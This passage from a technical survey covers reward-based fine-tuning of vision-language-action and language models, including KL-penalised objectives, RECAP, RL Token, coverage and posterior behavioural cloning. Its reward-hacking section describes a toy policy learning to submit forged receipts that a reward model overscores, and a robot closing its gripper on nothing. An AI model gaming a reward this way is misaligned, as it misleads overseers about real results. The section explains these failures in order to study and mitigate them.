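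Their test with two plates is more convincing on this point. The robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but only one plate earned a reward, and the instruction did not specify which. Over 44 runs, success rose after the first episode, once the robot had received feedback. This is good evidence that the model used reward from one episode to choose differently in the next.

### How the training objective determines the learned algorithm

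A model that learns from its history is in effect running a learning algorithm, and which algorithm it runs depends on its training objective. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) proved that a transformer with fixed weights can approximate a wide class of such algorithms over a limited number of steps. They also trained transformers to imitate three of these algorithms, including an optimal planner and Q-learning, and the transformers closely matched them.

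The main experiment removed the examples and left only reward. In each episode, the model had to identify a hidden target. It could call tools that gave unreliable evidence, but each call reduced the final reward for a correct answer. The task is small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible policy exactly.

A model rewarded only for the final outcome came closest to this optimal policy. A model rewarded at each step for immediate progress came closest to a short-sighted rule based on the benefit of just one more call. Both tracked the evidence about equally well, so the difference was in how they acted on it.

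The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one of two answers has an 80 per cent probability of being correct. Two tools are available, each independently right 75 per cent of the time, and each call multiplies the final reward by 0.98. One tool's result is not enough to change the best answer, so calling one tool and then answering earns $0.98\times0.8=0.784$, compared with 0.8 for answering at once. Under the short-sighted rule, the agent therefore makes no calls. A planner calls the first tool and stops if it supports the likely answer. Otherwise it calls the second, and switches answers if both tools contradict the likely one. This earns about 0.84.

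Step-by-step rewards can avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues prove that these rewards preserve the best final outcome exactly when, at every point, each action that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome. They tested this condition by gradually increasing the credit each action received for later progress, on a scale from 0 (immediate progress only) to 1 (all later progress). The trained models switched from short-sighted to planned behaviour between 0.5 and 0.7. In the test cases, the last conflicts between the step rewards and the final outcome disappeared between 0.9 and 0.95.

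The same difference appeared when they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on written descriptions of the tools, and it persisted when they reworded the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions among the tools made performance collapse, so the model was using their content. The prompt included each tool's reliability, which an agent that searches the web or debugs a program usually has to find out for itself.

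## Fine-tuning for one task

A model that adapts from its history doesn't change its weights, so it can only use what they already encode. If it still isn't good enough at a particular task, the developer has to train it further on an objective specific to that task. The options range from methods that need little compute to methods that need a lot.

| Option | What changes | What the developer needs | When it is enough |
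| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Only the input | A description or a demonstration | The task resembles what the model learned to predict |
| Further behaviour cloning | Some or all of the weights | Good demonstrations of the task | A person can show the behaviour at an acceptable speed |
| Small module on a frozen model | A small new network | A reward and a few hours of practice | The model fails mainly at one short, precise step |
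| Training the whole model with reward | All the weights | A reward, hundreds of long attempts and far more computation | The errors are spread over a long task |

According to Liu and colleagues, prompting works when the pretraining objective already matches the final task, or when the prompt can include demonstrations, as Gato's did. They favour fine-tuning when the dataset contains little near-expert behaviour or when the pretraining objective differs from the final one. In the first case, cloning a selected or newly recorded set of good demonstrations may be enough. In the second, the highest-scoring behaviour may not appear in any recording, in which case cloning can't supply it and the developer needs reinforcement learning.

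### Reward with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Maximising the new reward alone can destroy useful behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy that fine-tuning starts from:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

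The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure. The solution has a simple form, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Written out, the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$, so both terms fit inside one average:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}\Big].$$

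The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives one:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each action reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the action's reward.

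In the two-route example, let the behaviour clone be the reference policy, let $r$ be each route's mean payoff, and set $\beta=2$. Route A's weight is $0.8\,e^{3/2}\approx3.59$ and route B's is $0.2\,e^{8/2}\approx10.92$, so B's probability is $10.92/14.51\approx0.75$.

| Policy | Probability of B | Mean payoff | KL from the clone | Payoff minus 2 × KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
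| Optimum for $\beta=2$ | 0.75 | 6.76 | 0.71 | 5.35 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.61 | 4.78 |

Always taking B earns the most reward but does not maximise the penalised objective. With $\beta=10$, the policy that maximises it takes B 29 per cent of the time and earns 4.46, while with $\beta=1$ it earns 7.87. Whatever the value of $\beta$, this policy never chooses an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, which is one reason coverage matters.

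### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this solution as a change of belief. The reference policy is the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence. In the example, imagine that each route passes some test with probability $e^{(r-8)/2}$. B always passes, and A passes 8.2 per cent of the time. Given that a trip passed, Bayes' rule puts the probability of B at

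$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.082}\approx0.75,$$

the same as before. Fine-tuning approximates this updated distribution with a neural network.

Korbak and colleagues use the result to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, a pure return maximiser would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. A chatbot that can produce only one reply isn't useful, however good the reply is. Other methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising reward also work well, so Korbak and colleagues credit the success of penalised training to the divergence rather than to reward maximisation.

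The argument is weaker for robots. A person who wants a shirt folded may be happy with one reliable way of folding it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection for translation and summarisation, where users may care only about the best output. The interpretation is still useful for control because it distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly.

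In robotics, a reference policy also shortens the search. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, in simulation. They used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update.

| Training | Practice steps | Success in familiar scenes (%) | Success in altered scenes (%) |
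| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning only | 0 | 82 | 62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 64 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 77 |
| PPO, starting from the clone | 1 million | 87 | 69 |
| PPO with a penalty towards the clone | 1 million | 93 | 77 |

The penalty roughly halved the practice needed. Starting from the clone's weights without a penalty helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come only from the starting weights. This penalty differs from the standard one by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the new policy, and by fading to zero after 300,000 steps. The clone therefore guides the early search, but after the penalty reaches zero the objective is reward alone.

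### π\*0.6 and its method, RECAP

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) shows how Physical Intelligence trained an entire vision-language-action model with reward, using a method called RECAP. Policy gradients are hard to use with flow matching, so RECAP puts the reward information into the model's input and keeps a supervised loss.

**The value function.** The reward is −1 for each time step, with nothing added at the end for a success and a large penalty for a failure. In a successful attempt, the return is therefore minus the number of steps left. A separate network predicts the return from the camera images and the instruction, as a distribution over 201 bins. The researchers rescale the values for each task because long tasks would otherwise have much lower values than short ones.

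**The advantage.** During fine-tuning, RECAP compares the value at step $t$ with the value 50 steps, or one second, later:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49}r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$

If the network predicts 400 more steps now and 330 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is $-50-330+400=+20$, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops the box and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is $-70$.

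Each action gets the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. During fine-tuning, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but was slow, they set it so that only about 10 per cent did. Actions from a person who takes over to correct the robot always count as positive.

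**The policy.** The model learns to predict the recorded actions from all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. The researchers leave out the label 30 per cent of the time, which allows the same kind of guidance as in π0.7. With $I$ for a positive label, the improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{w}.$$

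Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The fraction has the same role as $e^{r/\beta}$ in the penalised objective, except that a larger $w$ moves the policy further from the reference. With $w=1$, the robot runs the model with the label set to "positive". In theory, the new policy is at least as good as the reference if the probability of the label rises with the true advantage. Amin and colleagues mostly adjust the threshold instead of $w$, because a high $w$ can make the robot's movements extreme and aggressive.

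RECAP first trains the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For a new task, the procedure is then:

1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the task, with every label set to positive.
2. Run it on the robot, record whether each attempt succeeds, and optionally let a person correct mistakes.
3. Add the attempts to the task's data, including the failures.
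4. Fine-tune the value function on all of this data, recalculate the labels and fine-tune the policy.
5. Return to step 2 if the policy isn't good enough.

Each round starts again from the pretrained weights, not from the previous round's, because this prevents the model from drifting over several rounds.

### RECAP and the lucky trips

The clone's average payoff in the two-route example is 4, so the true advantages are $3-4=-1$ for route A and $8-4=+4$ for route B. Labels based on these advantages mark only B as positive, so the conditioned policy always takes B and earns 8.

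RECAP has to estimate the advantage from the outcome of each recorded trip. A trip by A with a payoff of 12 has an estimated advantage of $+8$, so the 20 lucky trips by A are labelled positive along with the 20 trips by B. The policy then takes each route half the time, for a mean payoff of 5.5. These 40 positive trips are 40 per cent of the data, RECAP's usual proportion. Raising the threshold until only 20 per cent qualify leaves only lucky trips by A among the positives, and the mean payoff falls to 3. Keeping the original threshold and raising $w$ to 2 increases the mean payoff to 7, because every trip by B is labelled positive but only the lucky trips by A are.

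More practice also helps. If the new policy makes another hundred trips and the developer pools them with the old ones, the positives contain about 32 trips by A and 70 by B. The next policy earns about 6.4.

Luck matters less on a real robot than in this example, because the value function averages over what happens after the first second. Only luck within that second distorts the label. During pretraining, RECAP instead uses the result of the whole episode, which is noisier but requires only one run of the value network per example. Amin and colleagues found that this worked well with large, varied data.

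### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues allowed 200 to 600 seconds per attempt at the laundry, espresso and box tasks. Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the harder laundry task. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

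For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. Boxes took more data, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

The researchers also used the same robot data to compare RECAP with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which clones recorded actions with weights proportional to $e^{A/\beta}$. RECAP achieved by far the most successes per hour, while advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO is designed for a constant supply of fresh attempts, which a real robot can't provide, so this comparison is weak evidence about how PPO performs in a simulator. The two-route example suggests one advantage of RECAP's crude yes-or-no label. With one-trip estimates and $\beta=2$, exponential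 weighting gives lucky trips so much weight that the policy takes route A 88 per cent of the time and earns 3.6.

Other groups have had mixed results. *SimPT* (2026) reports that RECAP raised success in simulation from 66.6 to 76.5 per cent, with 1,400 trials per variant. It also identifies a weakness in the labels. If the value network has memorised how each attempt ended, it can predict the ending from the first frame, so no later action looks better or worse than expected. Labelling each attempt with a network that had not trained on it, and smoothing the values over time, raised success to 79.4 per cent.

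*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found no such gain on a robot that moves chess pieces. After 79,000 updates, plain cloning succeeded 30 per cent of the time, three versions of advantage conditioning 30 to 31 per cent, and cloning only the successful attempts 33 per cent. The label did affect the policy's behaviour. In the version that labelled whole attempts by their outcome, the robot succeeded 24 per cent of the time with the negative label and 30 per cent with the positive one, which only matched plain cloning.

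These tests may not reproduce the original method exactly. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open reproduction because the official code and model weights were unavailable at submission. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) replaced the shared value function with a separate network for each task. The evidence supports advantage conditioning as a workable way to use reward with a flow-matching model, but the gain depends on the task and label quality.

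### RL Token

Retraining billions of parameters is wasteful if a robot does most of a task well and fails only in the last few millimetres. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, freezes the large model while the robot practises and trains two small networks beside it.

The researchers first collect one to ten hours of demonstrations and fine-tune the large model, π0.6, on them. An added encoder compresses the model's internal features into a single vector, the "RL token". A decoder has to reconstruct the features from that vector, so the vector must retain most of their information. The researchers then freeze all of these components before the robot starts practising the task.

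At each decision, the large model proposes a chunk of actions $\tilde a$. A small network, the *actor*, receives the proposal, the token and the robot's joint or gripper positions, and outputs a revised chunk $a$ of ten steps. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the chunk's value $Q$. The actor minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[-Q(x,a)+\lambda\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2\big],$$

where $x$ is the token together with the robot's position. The second term is a KL penalty in another form. The actor outputs a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. The reference is therefore a narrow distribution around the large model's latest proposal.

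Early in training, when the critic's estimates are still poor, the actor could copy the proposal. The researchers prevent this by replacing the proposal with zeros in a random part of each training batch, so the actor also learns to produce actions without it.

A person judges whether each attempt succeeds and chooses when the actor takes over from the large model, which keeps practice focused on the 5 to 20 seconds that decide the outcome. After 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, depending on the task, the success rate at driving a small screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The robot also performed the critical step of plugging in a charger or an Ethernet cable about three times as fast.

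On the Ethernet task, further cloning on people's corrections reached a success rate similar to RL Token's, but the robot's speed was limited by the speed of those people. With RL Token, which trains on reward, half of the insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also learned to press the plug in and wiggle it, which nobody had shown it. Removing the penalty for departing from the proposed actions reduced performance more than any other change tested, because the actor then had to search among all possible chunks of 140 numbers. Replacing the token with features from a standard image network halved the number of successes in a given time.

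| | RECAP | RL Token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What learns from reward | The whole model | A small actor and critic |
| How reward affects actions | Through a label in the input | The actor maximises a learned value |
| What limits departures | The recorded behaviour | Distance from the model's proposal |
| When the policy updates | Between rounds of data collection | Continuously during practice |
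| Task length in the tests | Up to 10 minutes | A critical step of 5 to 20 seconds |

RL Token doesn't require retraining π0.6 during practice, so a developer can improve one difficult step in an afternoon. But the robot still relies on π0.6 to reach that step, and errors along the way lowered success on the full tasks. RECAP can correct mistakes anywhere in a long task, but it requires far more resources.

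### Loss of pretrained abilities

Fine-tuning can erase abilities that the new training data don't exercise. Suppose the instruction in every demonstration is "pick up the green mug", and a pink mug stands beside the green one. A policy can fit these demonstrations while ignoring the words, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so the loss doesn't penalise the network for losing its knowledge of colour.

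In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked their cloned policy for the pink mug, and it still picked up the green one in 90 per cent of trials. Within 10,000 training steps, cloning also removed 94 per cent of a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard set of questions about images. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal such a loss, because their test scenes resemble the training scenes.

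Their remedy adds two terms to the cloning loss. The first compares the model's internal features $H_u$ at each layer $u$ with those of a frozen copy of the original:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}=\text{average over layers of }\ \big\|H_u-H_u^{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2 .$$

The second makes the model name the direction of the next movement, such as "left" or "up", from the same image it uses to act. The program derives these words from the recorded actions, so nobody has to write them.

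With both terms, the model kept about 65 per cent of its original accuracy on the image questions. It picked up the pink mug in all 20 trials but placed it correctly in only 40 per cent of them. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with reworded instructions and rearranged objects, average success rose from 61.0 to 71.9 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent for anchoring alone. Almost the entire gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the direction words so that they no longer matched the movements, which indicates that the gain depends on the words' meaning.

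Freezing the original model completely would also prevent forgetting, but the frozen version scored only 43.1 per cent because its features could not adapt to control. A KL penalty on the actions cannot fully replace anchoring, because if the reference policy has already forgotten colour, staying close to it preserves the mistake. In reinforcement learning, the penalty does protect skills that the reference still has. Poyarkov and colleagues note that VPT's training collapsed after some initial progress when its developers removed such a penalty.

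### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, which Pantograph also reported for Pan, shows up as a growing gap between the training reward and an independent check of what happened.

Suppose the driver can also submit a forged receipt. A learned reward model scores this as 20, although the trip pays nothing. The reference policy submits a forged receipt on one trip in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the clone.

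| Penalty | Share of forged receipts | Average score | Average real payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy, before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $\beta=5$ | 2% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| $\beta=2$ | 60% | 14.7 | 2.7 |

With the weaker penalty, fine-tuning more than triples the score but lowers the real payoff. The stronger penalty limits the drop in payoff, but it also prevents the driver from learning to take B most of the time.

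*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes experiments on language models that support this caution. They compared the proxy reward, which the model trains on, with the true reward. At the same KL distance from the original model, an explicit penalty produced more proxy reward but no more true reward. A penalty can therefore keep a policy away from the worst errors in a reward model, but it doesn't correct them.

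A learned value function can contain errors of the same kind. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ALOE* that a RECAP-style value function could give a high advantage to a gripper closing on nothing during phone assembly. Such a function scores how promising a situation looks on average across everyone who contributed to the data, including people who took over from the robot. A policy that learns to seek a positive advantage may then learn to close the gripper on nothing.

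Their remedy is a critic that scores the action itself, assuming the current policy chooses the actions that follow. Several critics score each action and the lowest estimate is used, so one critic's overestimate isn't enough to give an action a high score. In the two-route example, such a critic averages each route's payoffs and scores B higher.

On laundry folding, the full method succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time. Success fell to 50.3 per cent when the critic's estimates no longer depended on the action, and to 45.0 per cent when the critic also learned from recorded returns, as RECAP's does. Each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the differences are suggestive but not conclusive. Yang and colleagues did not count empty grasps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing them.

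Developers can also improve the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. It tracked the gap between the training reward and an oracle's judgement, as well as failures that had begun to earn reward. Checking the meaning of the model's stated evidence reduced hacking, but rewarding keywords in it could create new shortcuts.

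For robots, the most direct protection is a person who judges the final result, as in RECAP and RL Token. That person needs a precise definition of success. Amin and colleagues' starting policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, which would count as success under a loose definition of "folded". They counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot met this standard 97 per cent of the time.

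## What pretraining must provide for reward-based fine-tuning to work

Reward-based fine-tuning starts from what the pretrained model already does. If every attempt at a task fails, all the attempts get the same score, so there is no basis for reinforcing one over another. This is why the gradient in Song and colleagues' derivation vanishes when the success rate is zero.

The main problem with a low success rate is the number of attempts needed to get a success. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 6 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and a 99.8 per cent chance in 6,400. A language model can write 6,400 short answers quickly, but a robot that makes one attempt a minute would need more than four days. Pretraining therefore has to put enough probability on the good behaviours that fine-tuning needs to find, a property called *coverage*. Developers usually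 monitor the average prediction loss instead, which is related to coverage, but one can improve while the other gets worse.

### Coverage and average loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of coverage for language models. Let $\pi_D$ be the process that produced the training data, $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a complete response. The *coverage profile* is

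$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

This is the share of the data source's responses that the model produces at least $N$ times less often than the source does, so a lower value means better coverage. $N$ corresponds to the number of attempts the developer can run. If the data source gives an answer 10 per cent of the time and the model gives it 0.1 per cent of the time, the model gives it 100 times less often, which counts as a failure for $N=50$ but not for $N=200$.

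The KL divergence, which is the part of the prediction loss that training can reduce, is the average logarithm of the same ratio. An average can hide a few very large values. Suppose that 100 problems each have one right answer, which the data always give, and that two models have the same average loss:

| Model | Chance of the right answer | Average loss | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ |
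| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 37% on every problem | 1.0 | 37% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Uneven | 99.9% on 90 problems, 1 in 22,000 on the other ten | 1.0 | 90% | 90% | 0.10 |

The uneven model does much better on a first attempt, but it would almost never produce a correct answer to its last ten problems, so fine-tuning would have almost nothing to reinforce there. Fine-tuning could improve the even model on all 100 problems.

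Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed. This method draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Evidence suggests that current reinforcement learning methods can also fail without coverage, but nobody knows the minimum conditions for them to succeed.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage, through the bound

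$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)} .$$

However, the guarantee is weak. With a divergence of 1, as in the table, a developer needs $N\approx60{,}000$ to be sure of covering 90 per cent of responses. The divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response. An excess loss of 0.01 per token becomes a divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the $N$ needed for the same guarantee then has 44 digits.

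In their graph-reasoning experiment, loss and coverage diverged during training. Small transformers had to find a path through a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each, most of them dead ends. In two of the layers, the path could continue through either an even-numbered or an odd-numbered node. In 90 per cent of graphs, the recorded path took an even node if the layer was even and an odd node if it was odd. In the rest, this rule was reversed. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the models to learn.

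The model was first pretrained on equal numbers of graphs for each rule, along with graphs whose recorded path was random, and then trained for 50,000 more steps on the 90/10 mixture. The KL divergence fell throughout, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, because the model could keep lowering its average loss by favouring the common rule. For large numbers of attempts, the coverage profile predicted the success rate better than the divergence did.

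Suppose, to simplify, that the model knows both rules perfectly but cannot tell which one applies. If it moves from an even split to the 90/10 split in the data, its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and its success on the first attempt rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But its success within five attempts falls from 97 to 94 per cent, because it now has only a 41 per cent chance of solving a graph that needs the rare rule in those five attempts. Something similar could happen to a rare task or robot in a generalist's training mixture, since it contributes little to the average loss.

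Developers can't calculate the coverage profile directly, because they don't know the data source's true probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a tournament between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival and counts the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The developer then selects the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, this procedure picked better models for repeated sampling than selecting the checkpoint with the lowest divergence.

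### Why next-token prediction often gives good coverage

By design, the graph experiment used data that the model could not fit. The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* applies to the more favourable case where the network can represent the data source.

The logarithm in the loss does most of the work. Whenever the model makes a training example $N$ times rarer than the data source does, that example costs it at least $\ln N$ more than it would cost a perfect model. A model that neglected many examples this badly would have a higher total loss than the perfect model, so it could not be the one that minimises the loss. With $n$ training examples, the coverage profile is at most roughly

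$$\frac{\text{model complexity}}{n\,\ln N}+\text{a term for responses the data were too few to reveal}.$$

The bound improves with more data, and its first term improves with more attempts. Unlike the divergence, the bound doesn't grow explicitly with response length.

A second graph experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues trained models on graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not. In 5 per cent of the graphs, the recorded path followed a rule that the models failed to learn, and each additional layer made that path less probable. Once a response is too improbable to appear in $N$ attempts, making it even rarer raises the loss but does not change the profile.

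The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss. The researchers prove that coverage can get worse with length when a simplified linear model is trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. In theory, rescaling the gradients so that a few prompts can't dominate removes this dependence on length. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales its updates, has a similar benefit.

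A model can also cover the data well and still miss many of the correct responses to a task. If only a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, a model that fails to cover 2 per cent of all the responses could be missing a fifth of the correct ones. If the source of the data never solves the task, a model that copies it perfectly won't solve it either.

### When a few demonstrations leave out an action

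Robot developers often have tens of demonstrations of a task instead of millions. Suppose a developer records only five trips in the two-route example. Drivers take route A on 80 per cent of trips, so the chance that route B never appears is $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent. In that case, a behaviour clone gives B a probability of 0. A policy-gradient learner that starts from this clone never tries B and keeps earning 3 per trip instead of 8, however long it trains.

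Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study this failure. They ask that the pretrained policy satisfy

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\ge\gamma\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

with $\gamma$ as large as possible. If $\gamma=1/10$, the policy needs at most about ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce any of the demonstrator's actions. They prove that ordinary cloning can fail to meet this condition for any positive $\gamma$. In their example, when demonstrations are too few, the clone leaves out a needed action at least half the time, and no amount of practice with the clone reveals which action is the right one.

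Adding a little random behaviour in every situation covers every action, but it also makes the robot act randomly when the demonstrations may leave no doubt about what to do, such as when it is carrying a full cup. To keep the clone's original performance guarantee, the random actions have to be so rare that finding a missing action can take a very large number of attempts.

Posterior behavioural cloning instead adds randomness only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It starts by treating all possible demonstrator policies as equally likely, updates this belief with the recordings, and averages over what remains plausible. If the recordings contain $T(s)$ visits to a state, and the demonstrator took action $a$ on $T(s,a)$ of them, the average is

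$$\hat\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A},$$

where $A$ is the number of available actions. For the two routes, $A=2$:

| Recorded trips | Clone's probability of B | Posterior mean for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 by A, none by B | 0 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| 4 by A, 1 by B | 0.20 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| 80 by A, 20 by B | 0.20 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |

If the driver chooses B with probability 1/7 on each trip, it has a 95 per cent chance of trying B at least once in 20 trips, and reward can then reinforce that choice. With a hundred recordings, the posterior mean and the clone give almost the same probability.

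Wagenmaker and colleagues analyse a version that mixes the posterior mean with the clone. After five trips by A, the two are weighted equally, so B has a probability of 1/14. They prove that this mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee. To find one of the demonstrator's rarer actions, it needs roughly $A+H$ times as many samples as the demonstrator, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. No method with the same guarantee can do much better when $H$ is no larger than $A$.

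A robot's continuous actions can't be counted in this way, so the practical method estimates uncertainty from disagreement:

1. Resample the demonstrations many times, so that each new dataset repeats some examples and omits others.
2. Train one simple action predictor on each dataset.
3. Measure how much the predictors disagree in each recorded situation.
4. Train the actual policy on the recorded actions plus random noise, with more noise where the predictors disagree more.

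All of this is supervised learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy with reward in several ways. In the simplest method, the pretrained policy makes a set number of attempts, and a value network learns from their successes and failures. The policy then proposes several actions at each step, and the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives average success rates on 16 simulated household tasks from Libero.

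| Pretraining | Before reward (%) | After 1,000 attempts per task (%) | After 2,000 attempts per task (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Equal noise in every situation | 20.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

Cloning and posterior cloning perform almost equally well before fine-tuning, so comparing only the pretrained policies would give a developer no strong reason to prefer either. Posterior cloning's gains after fine-tuning were smaller on the three single-task problems from another simulator, Robomimic. On its Square task, for example, success after 2,000 attempts was 56.8 per cent with posterior cloning and 54.4 per cent with ordinary cloning. But with a different fine-tuning method, which adjusts the policy's weights, posterior cloning needed about half as many attempts as ordinary cloning to reach 75 per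 cent success on the same task.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with only ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the posterior version from 7 to 13. When the task was to pick up a banana, which was absent from the demonstrations, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior version from 4 to 16. Across both tasks, the posterior version finished with 29 successes in 40 and the ordinary clone with 15. That difference is too large to be explained by luck in the test attempts, but luck in training is harder to rule out with two tasks.

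The benefit seems to come from the actions the posterior policy proposes rather than from more informative practice. In tests on a simulated block-lifting task, one policy collected the attempts, and either the same policy or the other one proposed actions afterwards. When the posterior policy proposed the actions, success was above 80 per cent whichever policy had collected the data. When the ordinary clone proposed them, success was 68.1 per cent if it had also collected the data, but 29.4 per cent if the value network had been trained on the posterior policy's attempts. A value network can pick the best action only from those proposed, and the posterior policy proposes a wider range.

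One paper proves that prediction tends to give good coverage, and the other that cloning can leave out essential actions. Both can be true because the coverage profile averages over the data source's responses, so a behaviour that the source rarely produces can add only a little to it. With five recordings and no trips by B, the profile is 0.2 for every $N$, which is poor, but more data would soon improve it. If drivers took B on only 1 per cent of trips, a hundred recordings would miss it 37 per cent of the time. The profile would then be just 0.01, which looks excellent even though the missing 1 per cent is the only behaviour that maximises return.

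Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the data source solves the task reasonably often. Their result applies best to a language model trained on a huge corpus, while the work on posterior cloning addresses states with little data. Posterior cloning can bring back an action that no recording contains, which rescaling the gradients would not do. However, it does so by giving some probability to every action in an uncertain state, so each action gets very little when there are thousands of them.

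### Whether reward adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

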